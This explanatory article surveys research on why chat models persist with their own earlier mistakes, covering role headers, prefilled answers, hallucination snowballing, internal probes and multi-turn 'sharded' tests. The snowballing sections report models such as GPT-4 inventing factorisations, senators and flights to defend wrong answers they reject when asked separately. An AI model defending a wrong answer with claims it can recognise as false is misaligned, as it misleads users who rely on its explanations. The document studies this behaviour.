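# Why language models persist with their own earlier mistakes in a conversation

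## How a chat model reads its own earlier answers

A large language model is a program that predicts text. A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model trained further to answer messages in a conversation. Chat models often persist with a mistake they made earlier in the same conversation. They may repeat the wrong answer, give false reasons for it, or hold to it after the user objects. Sometimes they do this with a claim that they label false when a user presents it in a new conversation.

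Researchers have measured this behaviour since 2023. They disagree about its cause, but they agree that a model's only record of a conversation is the text, which it processes again for every reply.

### Tokens and context

A model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, often by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, and appends it to the sequence. The model then runs again on the longer sequence, once for each new token in the reply. No step changes an earlier token, so the model can take back a wrong word only by writing more words after it.

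According to *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a model that is unsure of a fact spreads its probability over several candidates, some right and some wrong. Sampling picks one of them, which then becomes part of the fixed text the model uses as input at every later step.

The context is all the text a model takes as input when it produces its next token, including its own earlier replies and what it has written so far of the current one. According to *Conversation state*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, each request to OpenAI's models is independent. To continue a conversation, the developer sends the earlier user messages and replies along with the new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default for Claude. OpenAI can also store the history and attach it automatically, but it still bills every earlier token as input each time. A model's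 context window limits how much text fits, and for one 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the limit is 128,000 tokens of input and output combined.

On later turns, a model receives its first answer as text in the input, just as it receives the user's question. If a developer leaves that answer out of the request, the model has no other record of it.

Attention is the part of the network that connects a new token to the old ones. At each step the model assigns weights to the earlier tokens and takes more information from those with larger weights. Many units called attention heads each do this weighting separately. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) used a small experiment to isolate the effect one earlier token can have. Armstrong wrote yes-or-no questions about 120 subjects, including chess, and placed either a Yes or a No in the model's previous turn as its reply to one question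 ("Is chess a sport?"). Armstrong then measured how much the odds of a Yes to a different question ("Is chess physically demanding?") differed between the two cases. Each pair of conversations matched except for that single token, and they contained no request for the model to be consistent.

The token shifted later answers in all 22 models that Armstrong tested. These were open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network for anyone to run and inspect. In the three smallest chat models, the ten strongest attention heads accounted for the whole shift. In models with 70 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), the ten strongest heads accounted for only 28 to 40 per cent of it, so the larger models used many more heads to read the old answer.

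### Role headers

*Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts many openly published models, describes the usual way to show a chat model who is speaking. Software takes a list of messages, each labeled with its speaker, and joins them into one token sequence. Special tokens mark where each message starts and ends and which speaker it belongs to. The tokens that name the speaker are called role headers.

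Suppose a user asks for the sum of 1 and 1, the model replies "The answer is 3," and the user writes "Are you sure?" The model's input for its next reply is a single string containing all three messages in order. Each message has a marker before it that identifies it as the user's or the assistant's, and a marker after it that ends the turn. The string finishes with another assistant marker, and the model continues from there. Hugging Face warns that without this last marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

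An assistant turn is any message that the sequence marks as the model's. This marking can be minimal. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model, but Zephyr labels both speakers, while Mistral's format brackets only the user's messages, so the model's replies are whatever is outside the brackets.

The header is also the main evidence a model has about who wrote what. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed one passage in an assistant turn, in a user turn and in a system message, which holds a developer's standing instructions, and compared the network's internal states across the three versions. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the internal states for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two. Seven of those 13 also attributed the assistant version to themselves when asked who wrote it. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B,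 answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for the assistant version and at most 0.07 for the others, although the wording was identical and the model had not necessarily produced any of it.

Li and colleagues then edited the internal values that carried the distinction. When they gave the assistant version the values of the user version, the models largely stopped claiming the passage as their own. The reverse edit made models claim a user's message, though this effect varied widely in strength. These models, at least, treat words under the assistant header as their own. The remaining twelve models showed neither sign by these measures.

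*Slot Machines* (2026), a study of how models keep track of several people in one conversation, found that one part of the internal state held information about people from earlier assistant turns during later assistant turns. During later user turns, the same part held information about people from earlier user turns, so neither speaker's information had a fixed place.

### Inserted answers and own errors

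The header assigns a message to the model, so whoever writes the input can write messages that appear as the model's own. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude", and OpenAI's page gives an example conversation, a knock-knock joke, in which the developer has written the model's "Who's there?" in advance.

Experimenters also take advantage of this by placing an answer in the model's turn as if the model had written it. Such an inserted answer differs from an own error, which is a mistake the model generated itself. Armstrong's Yes and No were inserted answers, in a finished turn followed by a new user message. In the other method, prefilling, the experimenter writes the start of a reply and the model continues it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, prefilled replies with errors such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, and for comparison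 put the same error in the user's message.

Researchers can still insert a finished earlier turn into a conversation with a current commercial model, but fewer models support a prefill. Anthropic's interface accepts one for Claude 4.5 and earlier models and returns an error for newer ones, and Tsui found that most closed models did not support it. Tests that use a prefill therefore run mainly on open-weight models.

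Inserting a wrong answer into the conversation lets the experimenter show every model the same error in the same place and change only the header between conditions. If a model corrects the 3 in the user's message but not in its own turn, ignorance of arithmetic cannot be the reason. Errors that a model makes itself are harder to interpret, because a model often makes a mistake where it lacks the knowledge to catch one. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them again as a user's. The models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent of them. For the rest, Tsui could not tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or had failed to use it.

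Inserting a wrong answer lets researchers control the error, but the error may be one the model would almost never make unprompted, such as writing that 1 + 1 is 3. The model's own errors are, by definition, ones it was likely enough to write. Results for inserted answers may therefore not apply to the mistakes users encounter, so it matters throughout the research which kind an experiment used.

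### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train a chat model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but hasn't been specifically trained as an assistant. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example replies, preferences and rewards.

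Olmo 3, an openly documented family of models, illustrates how much data each stage of training can use. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which examined the 7-billion-parameter versions, pretraining used 6 trillion tokens. The developers then trained the chat version, called Instruct, on about 2.2 million example exchanges, followed by about 260,000 preference pairs, each a better reply and a worse one. They ended with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to a score for its outputs. The example exchanges came from several sources, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In such data, the assistant header often precedes text that another system wrote. From these examples, the model learns how an assistant's turn usually goes, including whether assistants in them ever admit a mistake.

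Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of working before they answer. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Olmo developers' report, covers the post-training of a reasoning version, Think, separately from that of Instruct. The working consists of tokens like any others, so an error or a correction in it can affect everything after it. The working can also carry over from one reply to the next. OpenAI's sample code adds the model's reasoning to the history for the next request, and Anthropic requires developers to return it unchanged while a model is using external tools.

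### Repeating, building on and defending

"Persisting with a mistake" covers three behaviours that experiments do not always keep apart.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested models that answer questions from retrieved documents. In one condition, the model had complete evidence for the right answer, along with a confident wrong answer in the assistant's voice. With the wrong answer present, one model, Nemotron, missed 102 questions it had otherwise got right, and got 18 right that it had otherwise missed. A model can lose a correct answer without repeating the wrong one, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether it copied the mistake or was only thrown off by it. In another comparison, the model Gemma received a confident wrong suggestion on 383 questions it had declined to answer without one. It adopted the suggestion on 160, still declined on 190, and gave a different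 wrong answer on 31.

A model builds on an error when it makes new false statements that depend on the old one. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reports an example from GPT-4, now an old model. Asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685, and in a separate session GPT-4 could tell that 13 does not divide 9677. Zhang and colleagues use the term hallucination snowballing for cases like this, where a model supports an earlier falsehood with further ones that it can recognise as false if asked separately. A model can also build on an error when it could not have recognised the new statements as false. Chakrabarti checked individual claims in long factual answers from Qwen3 models of several sizes and found that a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to lack support when the previous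 claim did too.

A model defends an error when it keeps it after someone objects, for example by restating that the capital of Australia is Sydney after a user points out that it is Canberra. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested a less blatant form of this with multiple-choice questions. A model received advice about the answer, in some cases after seeing its own first reasoning and answer again. When it had seen them, it was less likely to accept correct advice if its first answer was wrong, and also less likely to accept bad advice if its first answer was right.

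The three can occur separately. A model may repeat a wrong date in every reply and drop it at the first objection, or invent a supporting fact that it never mentions again. Some errors come from premature commitment, in which a model settles on an answer before it has the information it needs. Some remain after a request for intrinsic self-correction, in which a model must revise its answer with no outside information about whether it was right.

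Researchers have offered three explanations for why models stick with their earlier answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) proposes that when a model keeps its first choice against contrary advice, it does so because the choice is its own. Armstrong describes the earlier answer as text that the model treats as evidence about what is true or what should come next. Tsui proposes that models rarely learned to retract answers because post-training contained so few examples of an assistant correcting itself.

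## Defending a false answer the model can recognise as false

When a model gives a false reason for a wrong answer, it may lack the knowledge to do better. Zhang and colleagues devised the first experiment to distinguish this lack of knowledge from hallucination snowballing. In April and May 2023 they tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and they added the open-weight model LLaMA-2-70B-chat to the version they published in 2024. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the figures are out of date.

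### Committing to an answer in one step

Zhang and colleagues predicted snowballing on questions with two properties, which they call "initial committal" and "inherently sequential".

Initial committal means the model states its answer before its reasons. People often say Yes or No before explaining, and Zhang and colleagues expected chat models to do the same. GPT-4 opened with Yes or No on 95.67 per cent of questions and GPT-3.5 on 98.40 per cent. In the remaining replies, the model often committed to an answer within the first few words, such as "There is no record of".

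An inherently sequential problem takes many steps, one after another. Chat models are transformers, a type of network that does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A person checking whether 10733 is prime would try one divisor after another, but a transformer that opens with Yes or No has to work out the answer in the computation for that one token.

In 2023, William Merrill, one of the team, and Ashish Sabharwal proved the theoretical result behind this: in a single step, a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0, a class suited to highly parallel computation. Deciding whether a route connects two points on a map falls outside TC0 if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true. The case for primality is weaker because it depends on an unproven assumption about how much memory primality testing needs. The proof also concerns inputs above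 a certain size, so it does not show that a transformer cannot handle a five-digit number or a 14-city map in a single step.

If a question has both properties, the model has to guess. The guess then stays in the context, and the explanation that follows has to fit it.

### Three sets of 500 questions

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, and every question in a set had the same correct answer.

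- **Primes.** They drew 500 primes at random between 1,000 and 20,000 and asked whether each one was prime. The correct answer was always Yes.
- **Senators.** They asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and removed the pairs for which one had. The correct answer was always No.
- **Flights.** They listed twelve one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another. They chose cities with no route between them, so the correct answer was again always No.

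With the answers fixed this way, a model could defend a mistake only by making a specific false claim: a factorisation, a senator's name or a flight that was not on the list.

GPT-4, for example, said that 10733 is not prime and gave the factorisation 3 × 3577, which equals 10731. In fact, 3 cannot be a factor of 10733, because the number's digits add up to 14, which is not a multiple of 3. In one flight question, GPT-4 offered a route of five flights from city F to city I. Four of the flights were listed in the question, but the one from K to G was not, and the route needed it to get from the cities reachable from F to those that lead to I.

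Zhang and colleagues then extracted the claim from each wrong answer, using GPT-3.5 for factors and names and working by hand for flights. They asked the same model about each claim in a new session, without its earlier answer in the context. Asked "Is 10733 divisible by 3?", GPT-4 answered No. It also answered that K to G was not a valid flight. It had earlier named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania, but in the new session it answered that he attended Bowdoin.

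GPT-4 also falsely said that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College. The model confirmed the claim when the researchers checked, so they did not count it as snowballed.

| Set | Correct answer | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims it later rejected | GPT-3.5: wrong answers | GPT-3.5: false claims it later rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | Yes | 374 | 346 (92.5%) | 339 | 125 (36.9%) |
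| Senators | No | 435 | 323 (74.3%) | 153 | 98 (64.1%) |
| Flights | No | 442 | 417 (94.3%) | 410 | 396 (96.6%) |

Overall, GPT-4 answered 16.6 per cent of the questions correctly and GPT-3.5 39.87 per cent. Both models gave a justification every time they were wrong. Averaged over the three sets, GPT-4 rejected 87.03 per cent of its own false claims and GPT-3.5 about 66 per cent. The paper reports 67.37 per cent for GPT-3.5 because of a misprint that gives 98 out of 153 as 68.6 per cent instead of 64.1. LLaMA-2 answered a third of the questions correctly and rejected 93.67 per cent of its false claims.

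GPT-3.5 rejected nearly all its invented flights but only 125 of its 339 false factorisations. It did no better when asked again about most of its wrong answers on primes, so ignorance is enough to explain those. The higher rejection rates are far above the rates at which models caught their own errors in Tsui's test, which used only errors the models had already left uncorrected.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that models make these false claims to stay consistent with their earlier answer. They did not test this directly, since they never changed a model's opening word while keeping everything else the same. In a few cases, GPT-4 admitted its mistake and revised its opening Yes or No answer.

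### Step-by-step prompts and higher temperatures

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* came closest to a direct test by adding "Let's think step by step" to each question, which encourages a model to reason before it answers. GPT-4's average error rate fell from 83.40 to 3.87 per cent, and GPT-3.5's from 60.13 to 9.40 per cent. Both models answered every senator question correctly.

This is what Zhang and colleagues had predicted, but the prompt both removes the early commitment and gives the model many more steps of computation, so we can't tell from the drop in errors which change mattered. The perfect score on senators is also hard to interpret, because a prompt that only made the models more reluctant to say that such a senator existed would have produced the same score.

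The remaining errors still snowballed. GPT-4 rejected 55 of its 58 remaining false claims in a new session. In one reply, GPT-3.5 wrote that three flights left city E when there were only two, and it listed a flight to city C that it later recognised as false. The mistake came during the reasoning, before any final answer, so a snowball can start without a wrong Yes or No.

The prompt did not help LLaMA-2 overall. The model's average error rate was 66.67 per cent without the prompt and 66.87 per cent with it, because a much worse result on primes offset the improvements on flights and senators.

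For the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues combined three problems into one question. They asked, for instance, which of three states had ever had a senator who went to Princeton. Even with the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 was wrong on 56.87 per cent of these questions and GPT-3.5 on 60.20 per cent. Zhang and colleagues read the replies and found that the models had again committed to answers early.

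The main experiments used a temperature of zero, a setting at which the software always picks the most probable token. Higher temperatures make the choice more random. At 0.9, GPT-4's error rate was 81.67 per cent, barely lower than before, and it still rejected 84.87 per cent of its false claims. The wrong openings were therefore not a side effect of always picking the most probable token.

Beam search, another method, keeps several possible replies going in parallel and picks the most probable one at the end, so in principle it could abandon a reply that started badly. Zhang and colleagues ran it on LLaMA-2 with ten parallel replies. The model made fewer mistakes on primes (176 instead of 248) but more on senators (365 instead of 265). With either method, it gave exactly 1,000 wrong answers out of 1,500.

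They suspected that snowballing also occurs in ordinary long answers, where Chakrabarti later measured it and found that it grew stronger with model size.

### Snowballing or a habit of saying No

Giving every question in a set the same correct answer made false claims easy to check, but it left the experiment without a control. A model that tends to answer No to a certain type of question will score close to zero on one set and close to 100 per cent on another, whatever its ability.

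Some versions of GPT-4 did have such a tendency. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, took Zhang and colleagues' 500 primes, added 500 composite numbers (numbers that are not prime) and tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. When they asked for an immediate answer, the March version was right 59.6 per cent of the time and the June version 51.0 per cent, where guessing would give 50. With a step-by-step prompt the March version reached 84.0 per cent. The June version ignored the instruction, usually replied with a bare No, and called 98.7 per cent of all 1,000 numbers composite. (The paper prints 99.7, but its own two figures add up to 98.7.)

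The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* had already raised this problem with an earlier version of the study, which used only primes. It reports a test of the same models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. The essay concluded that all four models were guessing. Even when they listed every divisor to test, they mostly gave an answer without doing the divisions.

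Chen and colleagues found that the March version did better than that, correctly identifying 352 of their 500 composites. They had sampled from all composite numbers, including even ones, which probably made their test easier.

These results weaken the primes part of the original experiment. A wrong answer about a prime may have been a default reply, which the model then had to explain. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their tests in March 2024, GPT-4 called 494 of the 500 primes composite and rejected 478 of its 494 false factorisations. A model that answered No to every question about whether a number is prime or divisible would have produced almost the same results without recognising that any factorisation was false.

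In all three sets, the questions used for the check in the new session are all about false claims, so the right answer is always No. A model that generally tends to answer No would therefore seem to recognise its errors even if it did not.

Later studies have found a similar bias towards negative answers in many models. According to *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), rewording a neutral choice between A and B as a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to No by between 31 and 203 per cent in English. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models judging sentiment gave positive verdicts 39.9 per cent of the time on a continuous scale, but 24.6 per cent when they had to choose between two options. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models tend to say No when they lack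 the knowledge to answer a yes/no question. This is a particular problem when testing whether a model recognises that an answer is false, because it would also look that way if the model said No out of ignorance.

However, a general habit of saying No cannot explain the senator and flight results. The correct answer to the original questions in both sets was also No, but GPT-4 wrongly said Yes to 435 senator questions and 442 flight questions. If GPT-4 did not recognise any of these errors, it would have to have a habit of saying Yes to the original questions and No to the checks. This is possible, since Song and colleagues found that a question's format influenced models' answers more than the meaning of a negative reply did, but it is more complicated than the original explanation.

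The published examples also include some true claims. In the new session, GPT-4 confirmed that Hale had been a senator for New Hampshire and denied only that he had attended the University of Pennsylvania. But Zhang and colleagues did not report how often GPT-4 rejected true claims overall, which is needed to judge whether it could recognise false ones. If it had also rejected 94 per cent of the real flights on the list, its 94.3 per cent rejection rate for invented flights would not show that it could tell them apart. A rejection rate of only 5 per cent for real flights would clearly show that it could.

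Another reason the flights are the strongest evidence in the study is that GPT-4 had the full list of flights in its context both when it invented the flight and when it denied that the flight existed. To check the claim, it only had to look for one line in the list, without recalling facts or doing arithmetic.

### Images

Questions about pictures have the same advantage, because the evidence stays in the context throughout the conversation. Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, studied whether a falsehood that a model generates about an image could influence the rest of the conversation. For example, a model that has described a dog in a picture that contains none could go on to describe the dog's collar. Because the picture would still be in its input, missing information could not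 explain the second error, but misreading the image could. To check whether the model misread the image or followed its earlier mistake, a researcher could ask about the collar in a new conversation with the same picture.

### Evidence from inside the network

Looking at a model's internal states avoids the problem of the No habit because it does not depend on the model's replies. Researchers do this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal values to predict whether an answer is right.

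Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used ten datasets to train probes that detect wrong answers from the internal states of four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes worked best on the tokens that contained the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, the probe for Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.66, or 0.74 when they took the reading at the answer's own tokens. The internal states therefore contained information about errors that the model's verdict did not reflect.

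Orgad and colleagues then tested whether they could use this information to pick the right answer. They had a model answer each question 30 times, with some randomness, and chose the answer the probe rated most likely to be correct. On questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once, the chosen answer was correct far more often than the model's standard answer, by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. The gains were also large where the model alternated between a right and a wrong answer. The researchers suggest that training a model to predict likely tokens may override whatever favours true ones.

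This result may not apply to snowballing, for three reasons. The probe could only choose among answers the model had already produced, so it shows that a model can have the right answer available, but not that the model would find it in one attempt. A classifier can also detect information that the network doesn't use when it picks the next token. Finally, the models were answering each question for the first time, so the results do not show whether the signal survives after a model has committed to a wrong answer.

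The probes also transferred poorly between kinds of task. When Orgad and colleagues tested a probe on a kind of task it hadn't been trained on, it rarely did better than a simpler method based on the model's own token probabilities. They concluded that models have separate signals for different skills and no single internal marker of truth.

Others doubt that the signal is about truth. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge. If that is correct, a probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting recall, since recalled answers are often right. It could then miss a false answer that the model recalls easily.

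*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that when a model has learned the relevant fact, which is more common for well-known people and places, its internal signal of whether a claim is true comes from the connection between the question and the answer. Otherwise, the signal comes from patterns in the answer the model has generated. For an obscure senator, then, the signal may depend on the model's own wording, which could be wrong.

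### Confident errors without an earlier mistake

A model can also get a question wrong that it normally answers correctly, even with no earlier error in the context. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) first found questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one at temperature zero and five with some randomness. They then asked the same questions after a short introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project or two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test. The experiments covered base and chat versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters.

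Both introductions led models to give wrong answers, some with high confidence, to questions they had reliably answered correctly. For each model, Simhi and colleagues calculated the level of certainty that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and between 10 and 40 per cent of the wrong answers were above it. About a fifth of the wrong answers began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.5 in Mistral-7B, and at least 0.9 in the chat version.

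These errors recurred across the two introductions more often than chance would predict. For Mistral on trivia questions, 28 per cent of the confident errors made under either introduction were made under both, compared with 5 per cent for random sets of errors of the same size. *HACK* (2025) studies the same kind of error, in which a model is highly certain of a wrong answer although it can give the right one.

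Checking a model's confidence is therefore a poor way to catch these errors. Simhi and colleagues tested three methods that make a model decline to answer when its certainty is low, and all three missed a substantial share of the confident errors.

Their findings also expose a gap in the snowballing experiment. In the new session, Zhang and colleagues removed the model's earlier answer, but they also changed the question. The model first gave a factor of 10733 as part of an explanation, and was then asked whether 10733 was divisible by 3. If an irrelevant introduction is enough to make a model lose a fact it knows, the changed question might account for some of the difference between the two sessions. To show that the earlier answer caused the false claim, an experimenter has to ask the same question in the same words, with and without that answer.

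## Answering before the user has finished asking

People often leave details out of a first request and add them later. If a model answers the first message anyway, it has to guess at the rest, and its answer is still in the context when the missing details arrive. To measure the effect, Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 the same information either as one complete request or in pieces, with a chance to reply after each piece.

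### Splitting a request into pieces

A sharded conversation is a test that splits one complete request into pieces, called shards, and reveals them over several turns. The paper's example is a school maths problem: Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so how long will he take to have 60? The sharded version has five pieces:

1. How long will it be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
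2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two of them melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth piece, the obvious answer is 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours. The fifth piece adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, or 8 an hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours. A model that said 3 hours did the arithmetic correctly, but its answer became wrong when the user added the melting. The test is whether the model then drops that answer. This differs from GPT-4's invented flights, where the model had the full list from the start.

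Laban and Hayashi took about 600 requests from existing tests of six kinds of task: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, writing captions for tables, and summarising about twenty documents with citations. They used GPT-4o to split each request into pieces and reword them so that each made sense alone. The first piece always stated the overall goal, and the others had to work in any order. The researchers ran each split request as a single message and discarded it if models scored less than 80 per cent of what they scored on the original. Two team members then checked every remaining request by hand.

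A second model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had all the pieces and the conversation so far, and at each turn it revealed at most one piece, choosing the one that fitted best and putting it into conversational words. For example, if the model being tested asked how fast Jay worked, the simulated user could reply with the piece that contained that information.

GPT-4o-mini also sorted each of the model's replies into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an attempt at an answer. Software scored every attempt. The conversation ended when an attempt was correct or the pieces ran out, so the model could make several attempts. Nobody told the model that more information was coming.

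Each of the 15 models attempted every request ten times in each of three conditions, more than 200,000 conversations in all:

- **Full.** The model gets the original request in one message.
- **Concat.** The model gets all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list.
- **Sharded.** The model gets the pieces one at a time and replies after each.

Concat shows whether the splitting and rewording hurt performance. If a model does well in Full and Concat but badly in Sharded, it has trouble with the conversation, since Concat and Sharded use nearly the same wording. For two of the models, Laban and Hayashi also had the user repeat the earlier pieces, either at the end or at every turn.

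### Average performance, aptitude and unreliability

Models choose their words partly at random, so one run says little about how a model usually does. Laban and Hayashi gave each run a score S between 0 and 100 and calculated three figures for each request from its ten runs:

- **Average performance** = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₁₀) ÷ 10.
- **Aptitude** = the 90th percentile of the ten scores, which stands for the model's best runs.
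- **Unreliability** = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile, which is the gap between its best and worst runs.

Suppose a model solves the snowball problem in all ten Full runs. Its average and aptitude are both 100, and its unreliability is 0. In Sharded, it correctly answers 5 hours in six runs and stays at 3 hours in the other four. Its average falls to 60 and its unreliability rises to 100, but its aptitude is still 100 because its best runs are as good as before.

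Two models with the same average score can fail in different ways. Suppose each is tested on ten requests and averages 60. One might always solve six of the requests and never solve the other four, which gives it an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. The other might solve nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten and never solve the last, which gives it an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 90.

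### How much models lost

Every model scored lower in Sharded than in Full on every task. Laban and Hayashi give two figures for the loss that look inconsistent. In their introduction, average performance falls from 90 to 65 per cent, a relative drop of 28 per cent, but their headline figure is a drop of 39 per cent. They calculated the headline figure by dividing each model's Sharded score on each task by its Full score and averaging the results, so a task with low scores counts as much as one with high scores.

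GPT-4.1, for instance, fell from 91.7 to 70.7 on maths and from 26.5 to 13.3 on summaries. Maths fell more in points, 21 against 13, but summaries fell more as a proportion, 50 per cent against 23. The paper's detailed results also show a larger fall than 90 to 65, with the 15 models averaging about 84 in Full and 49 in Sharded on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers.

In Concat, models kept 95.1 per cent of their performance in Full, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The score is high partly because the researchers discarded requests that models handled badly as a single message, but the requests they kept still produced the large drop in Sharded.

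Average aptitude fell by 16 per cent, while unreliability rose by 112 per cent. In the Sharded setting, a model's best and worst runs on the same request differed by about 50 points on average. Laban and Hayashi conclude that models mainly lose reliability and keep most of their ability.

That conclusion depends on how the measures treat right-or-wrong scores. On a task scored this way, two successes in ten runs are enough for an aptitude of 100, so a model could fall from ten successes to two and the whole loss would count as unreliability. The figures are evidence that models could still solve most of these requests in at least some sharded conversations, but not that their ability stayed intact in the typical one.

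### Two pieces, temperature and translation

Few people would spread a short problem over five messages, so Laban and Hayashi tested whether the number of pieces mattered. They took 31 requests that had eight pieces each and merged pieces to make versions with two to seven. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with only two pieces, and further splitting made little difference. Receiving an incomplete request first hurt the models' performance, however little was missing.

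Lowering the temperature did not fix the problem. Setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 in Full, but in Sharded unreliability stayed at about 30 even when both the model and the simulated user ran at zero. Models are not perfectly repeatable at that setting, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change which token is most probable. This rarely matters in a single reply, but in a conversation one different word in an early reply can change the user's next message and everything after it.

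Translation was the exception. Laban and Hayashi gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ten-sentence German documents, two sentences per turn, and asked for a translation of everything so far. Neither model did worse than when it received the whole document at once. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, GPT-4o scored 40.9 in Sharded and 35.9 in Full. The researchers acknowledge that BLEU may miss errors that involve the whole document. Still, the result suggests that spreading a task over several turns does not by itself cause the drop. Each new pair of sentences adds to the translation without changing what the model has already written, whereas the later detail about melting snowballs makes the earlier answer wrong.

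### What happened in the conversations that failed

Laban and Hayashi examined the conversation records and proposed four causes. Models attempted answers too early, relied too much on their previous attempts, neglected the middle of the conversation, and wrote long replies that were likely to contain more guesses.

For the first cause, they sorted sharded conversations by how far each had progressed when the model first attempted an answer. They could do this only for Python functions and maths, because on the other four tasks models nearly always attempted an answer in their first reply. The table shows the average score for all 15 models and for two of them.

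| First attempt, by share of the conversation | All 15 models | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20% | 30.9 | 36.0 | 39.5 |
| 20–40% | 40.5 | 41.4 | 43.1 |
| 40–60% | 51.7 | 56.2 | 53.5 |
| 60–80% | 60.4 | 65.6 | 66.4 |
| Last 20% | 64.4 | 90.4 | 50.2 |

Every model scored higher when it made its first attempt latest in the conversation than when it made it earliest, although scores did not always rise at each step between, as with DeepSeek-R1. Laban and Hayashi suggest that a premature answer contains wrong assumptions, which then conflict with what the user says later.

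The pattern fits that explanation but does not establish it, because the researchers sorted the conversations afterwards rather than making models answer early or late. If a model tended to answer early on the kinds of request it found hardest, its early answers would score low even if answering early did no harm. The mix of tasks also matters, since models scored lower on Python functions than on maths in sharded conversations. Even when models made their first attempt latest, with nearly all the information available, they averaged 64.4, well below the roughly 80 they averaged on these two tasks in Full. Perhaps this was because of what they had said while waiting.

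The length of models' answers is evidence that they build on old attempts. In Python, database queries and summaries, a model's first attempt in a sharded conversation was about as long as its answer in Full, and each later attempt was longer. By the end, attempts were between 20 and 300 per cent longer than the answers in Full and Concat. Even correct Python programs were longer, averaging 850 characters in Sharded and 668 in Full. Sharded conversations contained the same information as Full, so the extra length probably came from parts of earlier attempts that the model had not removed.

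In one of the paper's example conversations, Llama 3.1 8B had to work out a total number of calories. In its first reply, it described four pastries that had nothing to do with the problem. It kept updating its invented details as the real ones arrived, and finally gave a figure for only the mini blueberry muffins.

In their summaries, models cited documents from the first and last turns most. After eight turns, 20 per cent of a summary's citations were to documents from the eighth turn, compared with 8 per cent each for the second and third. A model could therefore miss a correction in an earlier user message even if it did not favour its own answer.

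Laban and Hayashi studied reply length by comparing the ten runs of the same model on the same request, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain the result. Conversations with the shortest replies scored higher than those with the longest on five of the six tasks, and averaged 40.7 against 35.6 across all six. The exception was software tools, where longer replies went with better scores.

Other researchers attribute the losses to a mismatch between what a user means and what a model infers from the first messages.

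### Diagnosis with the question first or last

In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied when models saw the question. They tested 11 models on 1,035 medical cases with multiple-choice questions, splitting each case into pieces such as the patient's symptoms, history and laboratory results. In one version, the model saw the question and options at the start and was told to wait until it had enough information, but it could answer at any point and change its answer later. In the other, it received the same pieces in the same order but saw the question only at the end.

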